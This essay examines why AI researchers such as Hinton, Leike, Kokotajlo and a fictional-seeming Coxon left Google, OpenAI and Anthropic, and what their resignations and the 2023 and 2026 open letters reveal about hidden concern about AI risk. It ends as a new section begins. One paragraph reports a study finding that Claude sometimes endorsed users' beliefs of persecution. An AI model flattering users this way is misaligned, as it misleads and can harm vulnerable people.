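A researcher who has resigned from an AI company no longer has to worry about her manager's reaction, so what she says next may reveal what she used to hold back. Journalists often present such resignations as warnings about safety, which only partly fits the statements of six well-known researchers who left Google, OpenAI or Anthropic between 2023 and 2026. Geoffrey Hinton and Miles Brundage said they wanted more freedom to speak or publish, but both gave other reasons too. Daniel Kokotajlo left because he had stopped trusting OpenAI, then risked a large sum to stay free to criticise it. Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma left for other reasons and voiced criticism as they left. Ilya Sutskever praised his employer when he left.

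| Person | Role and date of leaving | Reason given | Money given up | New in public on or after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Part-time researcher, Google, April 2023 | Retirement at 75, timed so that he could speak freely | None reported | Called AI an "existential threat"; later put the chance that it wipes out humanity at 10–20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost trust in OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly | Risked about $2 million | Accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI |
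| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI, May 2024 | A personal project | Not disclosed | No criticism in his farewell |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, OpenAI, May 2024 | Long disagreement over priorities | Not disclosed | Said safety had come second to products |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness, OpenAI, October 2024 | Limits on publishing, independence, work largely done | Not disclosed | Said no frontier AI company was ready for AGI |
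| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic, February 2026 | Wish to act with integrity and to write | Not disclosed | Said staff faced pressure to set aside "what matters most" |

### Why Hinton left Google

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Hinton had quit Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. The same day, he objected to the suggestion that he wanted to attack the company. According to the German broadcaster DW, he wrote on Twitter that he had left to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He sounded more constrained in an interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*. He said he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and that "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

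In later accounts, he gave more weight to his age. In an oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he said he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. A year later he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that he had mainly wanted to retire, since he was 75 and making more mistakes when he programmed. He said safety affected only the exact date, because he wanted to talk freely at an MIT Technology Review conference that week. He also said he could have spoken about safety while at Google, which had encouraged him to stay and work on it. But "you kind of censor yourself," he explained, because it felt wrong to say things that would damage his employer, even if he could get away with it.

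In 2023 Hinton said he couldn't speak while Google paid him, but in 2025 he said he could have. He made the first statement closer to his departure, but the second is less flattering to him now that he is famous for his warning, so he had little reason to invent it. The two accounts of why he left are easier to reconcile, since he could have retired because of his age and chosen the date because of the conference.

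Hinton admitted to self-censorship more plainly than any of the other five. He expected that speaking out would harm Google, and he held back out of loyalty rather than fear of punishment. Neither whistleblower protection nor an end to non-disparagement agreements would remove that kind of reluctance.

### What Hinton said before and after

The best way to test whether a job kept a researcher quiet is to compare her public statements from before and after she left. If they match, she probably wasn't holding much back. If they differ, she may have been holding back, but she may also have changed her mind, or interviewers may have asked her different questions. Telling these explanations apart requires some evidence of when she came to believe what she now says.

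Hinton had doubted since at least 2015 that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, but at that time he thought such a machine was many decades away. In January 2023, while he still worked at Google, Brooke Gladstone interviewed him for On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. She asked whether any uses of AI concerned him, and he named autonomous weapons. When she asked for something subtler, he said he hesitated to predict more than about five years ahead and talked about progress in medicine and weather forecasting. When she asked about the singularity, he predicted a kind of symbiosis in which AI would make people far more competent. He did not mention machines taking control. By the time the programme aired, he had left Google and was urging people to worry about "how we stop these things getting control over us".

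Hinton spoke publicly about the risk while he was still at Google, although these two statements alone might suggest that the company had kept him quiet. In March 2023, more than a month before he left, a television interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Hinton laughed and would not give a number, but said it was "not inconceivable". He said he had recently thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away and now thought it might be 20 years or less. When the interviewer asked whether he shared the fear that nobody knows what a much smarter system would do, he answered, "I do a bit."

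Hinton attributes his change of mind to a "eureka month or two" around the time of ChatGPT's release. A Google system called PaLM had explained why a joke was funny, which he had always regarded as a sign of real understanding. He had also realised that digital systems share knowledge far better than brains do, because identical copies of a network can pool what each has learned. He had already made this second point to Gladstone in January, when he described 10,000 copies of a network sharing their knowledge. So he already held one of the main premises of his later warning, but did not publicly draw a warning from it. He may not yet have seen what it implied, or he may have seen it and kept it to himself.

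There are some signs that Hinton kept some of his concerns about AI to himself while at Google. He said at the start of May that he had been unable to sleep for months (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*), so he was probably already troubled before he left. He had also declined to sign two open letters about AI that spring, explaining that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit.

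Two days after the Times report, Hinton told the conference "I'm sounding the alarm" and said he now saw AI as a fairly imminent existential threat, according to MIT Sloan. This was much stronger than "I do a bit". A change of mind probably explains most of the difference between January and May, and self-censorship some of the difference between March and May. If so, he concealed the strength of his worry while at Google for a few months at most. The 10 to 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to what he concealed, because it comes from later interviews and he told Bartlett it was "just gut".

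### What Leike said before and after

Jan Leike's case gives a clearer answer, though about a different belief. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He could hardly have hidden his concern about such systems, since his job was to find ways to control them. OpenAI also appeared to take the problem seriously. In July 2023, it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

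Leike explained his resignation on X the day after his last day at work in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he feared that the company was not on course to solve problems such as security and monitoring.

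If Leike's account is right, he had held the view in this post for some time and had argued for it inside the company, so a sudden change of mind cannot explain the post. He had kept his judgement of how OpenAI was handling the danger from the public, and that judgement is separate from his estimate of the danger itself. The AI Impacts questions about extinction would not have revealed it, even if he had answered them with complete honesty.

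Leike is the only source for when the disagreement began, which weakens this comparison. He gave his account after the break and may have remembered the disagreement as older than it was. His complaint about computing power has some support, since another member of the team told a journalist that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of what it had promised. Later that month Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so he had evidently not turned against companies that build advanced AI.

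### What a financial sacrifice shows

Kokotajlo said he joined OpenAI in 2022 hoping it would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI, but gradually lost trust in its leaders. When he resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. According to TIME, he put his "freedom to speak up" ahead of the equity he stood to lose, which he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

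He wrote soon afterwards that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future but was not sure yet what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. He was also still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. His willingness to pay for the freedom to criticise OpenAI is good evidence that he distrusted the company, but only indirect evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

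Such a sacrifice makes a statement more credible because an insincere person would rarely accept the loss. Suppose someone who isn't worried about AI expects to gain $200,000 in fees and donations by posing as a worried insider. She will do it if it costs her nothing, but not if it costs her $2 million. Someone who thinks her warning could help prevent a disaster may give up the $2 million anyway. Listeners who see that sacrifice can therefore rule out most people who only want attention or modest gains.

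Giving up money to speak is weaker evidence of sincerity if the speaker expects somebody to repay her. Supporters discussed raising money for Kokotajlo, but only after he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI soon announced that it would not cancel former employees' equity, so he may have lost much less than he feared. That does not weaken the evidence of his sincerity, which depends on what he expected to lose when he decided.

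Kokotajlo's financial sacrifice doesn't show whether he was right, because people sometimes give up a great deal for mistaken beliefs. When he accused OpenAI of recklessness in The New York Times, Platformer noted that he made only one specific complaint in the article. He said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Finding out who was right required test records and dates.

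We should not doubt people just because they gave up nothing by speaking. Hinton joined Google at 65 to earn enough to provide for a son with learning difficulties, and by 2023 he had earned it. He told Bartlett that, unlike colleagues still in the industry, he was old and unemployed, so he could say what he liked. A researcher of 30 with the same opinions and most of her wealth in her employer's shares could lose far more by expressing them. The public therefore hears disproportionately from people who have little to lose by speaking.

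### Sutskever, Brundage and Sharma

Sutskever helped remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, and after Altman's return he almost vanished from public view. His silence led to much speculation about what he had seen inside the company. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Fortune (2024) took this to suggest that safety was not his reason. The project was a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

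Two years later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Sutskever's resignation among several "safety-motivated" exits. His farewell does not support that, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because people who leave jobs tend to be polite and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time prohibited criticism. If he privately doubted that OpenAI's AGI would be safe, he was falsifying his view rather than just keeping quiet. Only a private record from that period could settle the matter.

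Brundage explained his decision to leave in more detail than the others did. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but for him the limits had "become too much". He also left because he wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he had set out to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

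According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, berated Helen Toner, then a member of the company's board, for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

Brundage also expected people to believe him more readily once he had left. He thought policymakers needed to act more urgently because AI was improving quickly, but people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from industry. So a researcher may say more about a danger after leaving because people are more likely to believe her, even if she was never afraid to speak before.

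In the same post, published a few days before he left OpenAI, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, there was no pluralistic ignorance among them on this point, and his statement may have surprised outsiders without telling his colleagues anything new. He still advised most people who could get a job at OpenAI to take it.

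Sharma led the team at Anthropic that studied safeguards against misuse and other harms. He published his resignation letter on 9 February 2026, his last day, and *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints it in full. News reports concentrated on the phrase "the world is in peril", but Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to live by one's values, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also praised his colleagues warmly and said he had achieved what he wanted there. He hoped to explore a poetry degree and to practise "courageous speech".

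That last phrase could mean that he had been holding something back, but he did not say what. Landymore complained in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that the letter was "painfully devoid of specifics". He added that resignation letters in the AI industry sometimes advertise the person leaving or a new company, though he conceded that poetry hardly fitted that pattern.

Sharma published unwelcome findings while at Anthropic. In the week before he resigned, he and his co-authors released a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They found that Claude sometimes endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. His letter gave no example of the pressure he said staff faced. The letter is weak evidence that Anthropic's researchers were hiding fears of an AI catastrophe.

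### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign are not a random sample of a company's researchers. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). When worried people leave, the remaining staff are less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

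In a hypothetical company of 100 researchers, 20 are privately worried about a catastrophe. Ten of them leave, along with two of the other 80. Worried researchers now make up 83 per cent of the 12 who left and 11 per cent of the 88 who stayed. A journalist who interviews former staff will greatly overestimate how common the worry was, and a survey of current staff will show about half the original rate.

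Resignations can also cause one another. Sutskever's departure was reportedly what finally led Leike to resign. After Brundage left and OpenAI dissolved their team, one of his colleagues saw no place to continue the same kind of work and resigned too. Several resignations that follow from a single dispute are weaker evidence of widespread concern than the same number of independent resignations.

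The public also hears less about people who leave without issuing a warning. Hawley mentions two other researchers who left Anthropic in early 2026 and said only that they were going to "start something new". A third, Dylan Scandinaro, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI to become its head of preparedness. His announcement warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and he saw a job at another frontier AI company as a way to act on that concern. One former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant factor in leaving, but that its safety policies were not. Readers who know only that a safety researcher has quit cannot tell which of these motives the researcher had.

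Those who stay may be less worried, or may think they can do more good from inside. Brundage considered safety and security work at OpenAI particularly valuable, and Leike ended his resignation post by telling his former colleagues that he was counting on them. Hinton has suggested that many researchers do not think much about the long term. He told Fortune that curiosity drives them to solve the problem in front of them, such as getting a computer to recognise images, and that they do not start by asking what will become of humanity.

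Bartlett, who regularly invites AI insiders onto his podcast, told Hinton that many of them will talk in private but hesitate to speak publicly, perhaps because they still have a stake in the industry. He was speaking partly from experience, but he gave no names or numbers and did not say whether their private comments were about catastrophe.

By 2026 some researchers were speaking publicly while still employed at AI companies. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, said publicly that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Lichtenberg reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers also backed Coxon's account. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing"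 AI development. Like the researchers who left, these people chose to speak, so their views may not be typical of those who stayed. Someone could also sign the letter without expecting a catastrophe.

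## How private concern became public in 2023 and 2026

By the summer of 2026, researchers no longer had to resign before warning about AI in public, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies issued a warning together. People can become willing to speak up when they learn that their colleagues agree, even if they learn nothing new about AI. Common knowledge explains why a published list of names has this effect, and a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter explains why people can start speaking up so suddenly.

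### Common knowledge

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Ana and Ben work at rival companies and both privately want the industry to slow down, but each will say so publicly only if the other does too. A journalist tells each of them, in confidence, that the other wants a slowdown. Ana knows Ben's view, but she doesn't know that he has learned hers. She thinks he may still believe he is alone and keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too. Ben reasons the same way about her. If both names appear on a published list of supporters of a slowdown, each can see that the other has seen it, and this reason for waiting disappears.

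An anonymous survey can correct a researcher's mistaken guess about how many colleagues are worried, but it doesn't show whether those colleagues would speak up.

### The threshold model

In the model Granovetter published in 1978, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before she will. If ten worried researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the one with a threshold of 0 speaks unprompted. The one with a threshold of 1 then speaks, followed by the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

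If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first researcher still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak, so no one joins her. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and all ten are as worried as before, but an outsider would see one eccentric instead of a profession united in concern.

The silence is just as easy to break. If an organiser persuades one of the two researchers with a threshold of 2 to speak early, the other joins in, and the rest follow until all ten have spoken. Organisers of open letters do something similar when they collect signatures privately and publish them together, so nobody has to go first.

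A person's threshold depends on both how worried they are and what they have to lose. A mildly worried professor with a permanent post may have a threshold of 0, while a frightened junior employee may have a threshold of 9. People in the model also don't have to believe what they say. Someone with no opinion about AI might join in after seven colleagues because her silence would by then look odd. A sudden wave of warnings could therefore come from people who had long hidden their concern or from people going along with their colleagues.

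### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. According to Time, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wrote in a preface that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. They wanted to open discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

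Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told The New York Times that even people in AI commonly believed only a handful of their colleagues feared disaster, although many would express such fears in private. He was describing both self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance. As an organiser he had heard from many worried people, but worried people were also the most likely to confide in him. A year earlier, the NLP metasurvey had found no such misjudgement about catastrophe among NLP researchers. Hendrycks may have been right about other parts of the field, but nobody had measured whether researchers there misjudged their colleagues' views.

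The May statement was easy to sign because it was short, proposed no policy and criticised no company. An open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in AI development, which many people could reject while still worrying about extinction. Hinton signed the May statement after leaving Google, where he had refused to sign two earlier letters. Demis Hassabis signed it while running Google's AI laboratory, so at least one senior person at Google could publicly call extinction a serious risk, as long as he didn't accuse anyone of causing it.

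The statement was so short that signing it revealed little about how worried a signatory was. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 50 per cent. The statement did show that concern was respectable among the field's leaders, which could have made others more willing to voice their own. No survey measured what researchers thought their colleagues believed both before and after the statement, so it is hard to show that it had this effect. The AI Impacts surveys found no rise in private concern between 2022 and October 2023, so growing worry across the field probably does not explain the statement.

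### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI used the same reasoning in a dispute over military AI. The Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models in ways Anthropic had refused to allow, including mass surveillance within the United States and killing people without human oversight. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", the employees urged their own companies to refuse too. They accused the government of trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

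The organisers, who came from outside the companies, checked that signatories were current employees but let them withhold their names from the public. A publicly anonymous signature still adds to the visible count, so it can help sway a colleague who is waiting for enough others to act. It is less useful to someone who is waiting for a particular person, such as her manager.

The letter had just over 200 signatories on the evening of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, about half of them anonymous, and by 10 March Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900. The number could have grown this way because people were waiting for each other to sign, or because each person signed on hearing of the letter and the news took time to spread.

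The signatories objected to particular uses of AI, and the letter is not evidence that they feared extinction. But it showed employees of rival companies that they could organise in public within days. The day after the early count, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to a memo that Axios obtained.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

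On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement about the automation of AI research. They warned of a "real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. Their only request was for the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

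OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week earlier, so some people may have signed because of a new concern.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day there were 1,224, and the blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The list grew by about 17 per cent after publication, whereas the number of signatories to the February letter had more than quadrupled from its early count. If the July signatories had been waiting for each other, most of them stopped waiting before the list was public.

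Several of the industry's most powerful people signed, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive and had little reason to expect him to punish her. Because signing carried so little risk, the list is weak evidence that employees had been hiding dissent from their employers. Some may have signed because their managers had.

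Yet 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or 24 per cent, were anonymous on the first day, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. That is about half the anonymous share that Engadget reported for the February letter, which is consistent with people hiding their names less when their employers approve. The comparison is rough because the two letters drew on different companies and the February signatories were also opposing the Pentagon. The anonymous signatories in July may have feared online abuse, a future employer or the government more than their current manager.

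Most employees did not sign. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These figures don't show how many of the others disagreed. Many had probably not seen the statement, or worked in sales or administration and felt it was not their place to sign.

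The wording also limits what can be inferred from the signatures. As thezvi points out, the drafters wrote "pace" rather than "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out the danger of extinction, so people could sign without accepting any particular view of the risk. Nate Soares, who advocates blunter language, thought the statement was still "softpedaling". He would have preferred one saying that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed with Soares on the substance but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop".

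If thezvi is right, the organisers faced the same trade-off between candour and safety that Miller describes for a single person, but across a whole industry. A weaker statement attracts more signatures, but each signature then reveals less about what the signatory believes. Outsiders who read only the statement could underestimate how worried some signatories were and overestimate the worry of others.

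Seventy signatories added public comments, and their views varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" towards machines that improve themselves. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good without careful planning first. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

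Two of the signatories who commented hoped the statement would help create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need a way to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different companies, in both China and the United States, can all see that the others also want to slow down.

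Whether Klingner is right depends on what the companies want. Suppose each of two companies values slowing down together at 3, racing each other at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing ahead while the other slows is worth 2, each prefers to slow down as long as the other does, and common knowledge of that preference may be enough to get both to slow down. But if racing ahead alone is worth 4, each company will race whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and to escape it the companies would need more than knowledge of each other's wishes. They would need an agreement that someone can verify and enforce, which may be why the signatories asked for tools as well as a show of agreement.

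### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July statement under his own name. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030.

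He also made one of the most direct insider claims of self-censorship. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If they softened their views only for the public and told colleagues what they thought, that would mislead outsiders without causing pluralistic ignorance inside the companies.

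Coxon had worked alongside such people, so his claim deserves more weight than an outsider's. But he named nobody and gave no dates or quotes to compare with a published interview. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible. His account suggests that many people at OpenAI weren't hiding much fear because they didn't feel much.

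Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because employees had to stay for six before any of it vested. He said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Someone who wanted the money and the attention could have waited two more months. His leaving early is good evidence that he was sincere, although he still owned equity in OpenAI and did not say how much he had forfeited. It is weaker evidence that he had judged his colleagues correctly.

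He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would come under pressure to do so. He also thought that people at the company sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Three safety researchers still employed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity. He estimated the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years,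 and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Lichtenberg reported that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies confirm that some of Anthropic's senior safety staff were very worried, but they are weaker evidence that people had been hiding it. Hubinger endorsed what Coxon had written about the danger, and Benton's two-word reply could apply to most of the post. None of the published replies identified an executive who had told a journalist one thing and a colleague another. Marks's remark about seniority expressed a belief about what other people believed, though he was well placed to form it.

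All three worked on safety at the same company and had probably discussed these questions with each other, so their views are not independent. AI safety specialists are also likely to be more worried than the average employee.

Their replies do show that a person could say such things publicly while working at Anthropic. One reason is that the companies need their best researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after people, and loose rules about what they could post on X. A researcher whom every competitor wants to hire has little reason to fear dismissal, so in Granovetter's terms her threshold is low. A junior employee whose visa depends on her job may see the same replies and still think it too risky to join in. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a few weeks later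 gave such employees another reason for caution.

### The reaction in Congress

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

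Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Congressional leaders showed much less urgency. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and its Speaker planned a vote on data centres but no wider bill on AI.

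The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The remark is a small example of how, during a public panic about AI, the pressure can shift to sceptics, who may then prefer not to be named.

Coxon also agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had invited AI whistleblowers to give evidence at the same hearing as representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected to testify. One of Menin's proposals would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties AI companies paid because of their reports. That would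 make speaking up less costly, but give future whistleblowers a financial motive that Coxon did not have.

### Staff opinion in November 2026

On 24 November Axios published a report, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, wrote that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their most powerful internal models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

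The sources were people "familiar with the internal debates", so some may not have been employees. Even if all of them were, two dozen people is a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 who worked at the two companies, according to the LinkedIn figures, and Mills gave no number for "many". People worried about a model also have more reason to contact a journalist than people content with it. The report is good evidence of serious disagreement within the companies, but not of which side had more support.

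If staff were debating whether to train new models at all, the worried ones were evidently sharing their fears with colleagues. They withheld their names from the public, perhaps because they were discussing confidential systems. They mostly feared something more immediate than extinction, that their companies would release a model they could not control.

Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that executives were privately afraid and Marks's claim that senior staff were the most concerned. The employees may have been talking about different executives. Or an executive may fear superintelligence in five years but feel confident about the model her company wants to release next month. Staff may also have misread their managers. If executives toned down their fears in company meetings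 as well as in interviews, employees would wrongly conclude that they were calm. This kind of misjudgement is central to pluralistic ignorance, but only private records of what the executives thought could confirm that it happened.

### Revealed beliefs or new ones

Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, a process by which a belief can spread mainly because people keep hearing it. When someone expresses a fear and others repeat it, it seems more plausible to the next listener. Some people repeat it because they take the number of believers as evidence, and others because agreeing has become good for their reputation.

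The first of these motives can lead people to count the same evidence many times. Suppose a member of Congress hears fifty colleagues say that AI could kill everyone. She may feel she has fifty separate reasons to believe it, even though all fifty colleagues are relying on Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply. As Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The post's 100 million views are therefore no reason to trust Coxon more than earlier researchers who said much the same to smaller audiences.

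The timing suggests that the strength of Coxon's argument was not the only reason he reached so many people. Lichtenberg points out that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, so many Americans were already hostile to the AI industry. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups to spread the news, but thinks that Coxon acted sincerely and that nobody expected such a large response.

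For the public, then, the episode probably created many new beliefs. It is much less likely to have created the beliefs of the researchers who spoke, because the main figures in the debate had said similar things before:

| Who | What they had said or signed before September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20% |
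| Elon Musk | Put the risk as high as 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" |
| Anthropic | Called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |

Axios wrote that Hubinger's position had "been echoed for years" by the most influential people in AI. His estimate of more than 10 per cent was also not unusual among researchers surveyed anonymously. In 2023, 38 per cent of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent probability, although they were not asked about the next decade. Hubinger used blunter words than most, at a time when far more people were listening. His signature in July was consistent with strong concern, but it did not reveal his estimate, so it is not evidence of whether he had been softening that estimate.

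Amodei's figure fits poorly with Coxon's claim about softened language, since publicly giving a one-in-four chance of disaster does little to reassure people. However, "really, really badly" is vaguer than "kill us all", and Coxon wrote of "many" executives, not all of them.

Some of the concern inside the companies was new. Several people who commented on the July statement said they had recently changed their minds. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that AI was moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier and that he was "quite scared". Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Axios journalists who had talked to dozens of insiders for months found them "increasingly spooked". People who became more worried because of what AI systems did in 2026 had not been hiding that extra worry in 2025, and their colleagues may not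 have influenced them.

Colleagues can still influence how a person interprets such events. Lambert thinks that working at a frontier AI company, especially Anthropic, distorts people's forecasts because out-of-touch behaviour comes to seem normal there. He describes the atmosphere as one of "religious energy". He bases this view on conversations that he and his friends have had with staff. He also expects AI to improve itself more slowly than they do, and they may think their forecasts reflect better information rather than distortion. But if he is right, employees could be honest about their own fears and accurate about their colleagues' fears while all overestimating the danger.

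Lambert believes that a substantial group of employees at frontier AI companies shares Coxon's views, though he is not sure they are a majority. The two 2026 letters and the replies to Coxon cannot settle the question, because they come only from people who chose to sign or reply.

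## Reasons to overstate concern or to hide doubt

Researchers who warn about AI in public may be exaggerating their private concern. Critics have suggested that they do so to advertise a product's power, to win regulation that favours large companies, to attract attention or funding, or to fit in with colleagues who expect worry. Warning of extinction without believing in it is a form of preference falsification.

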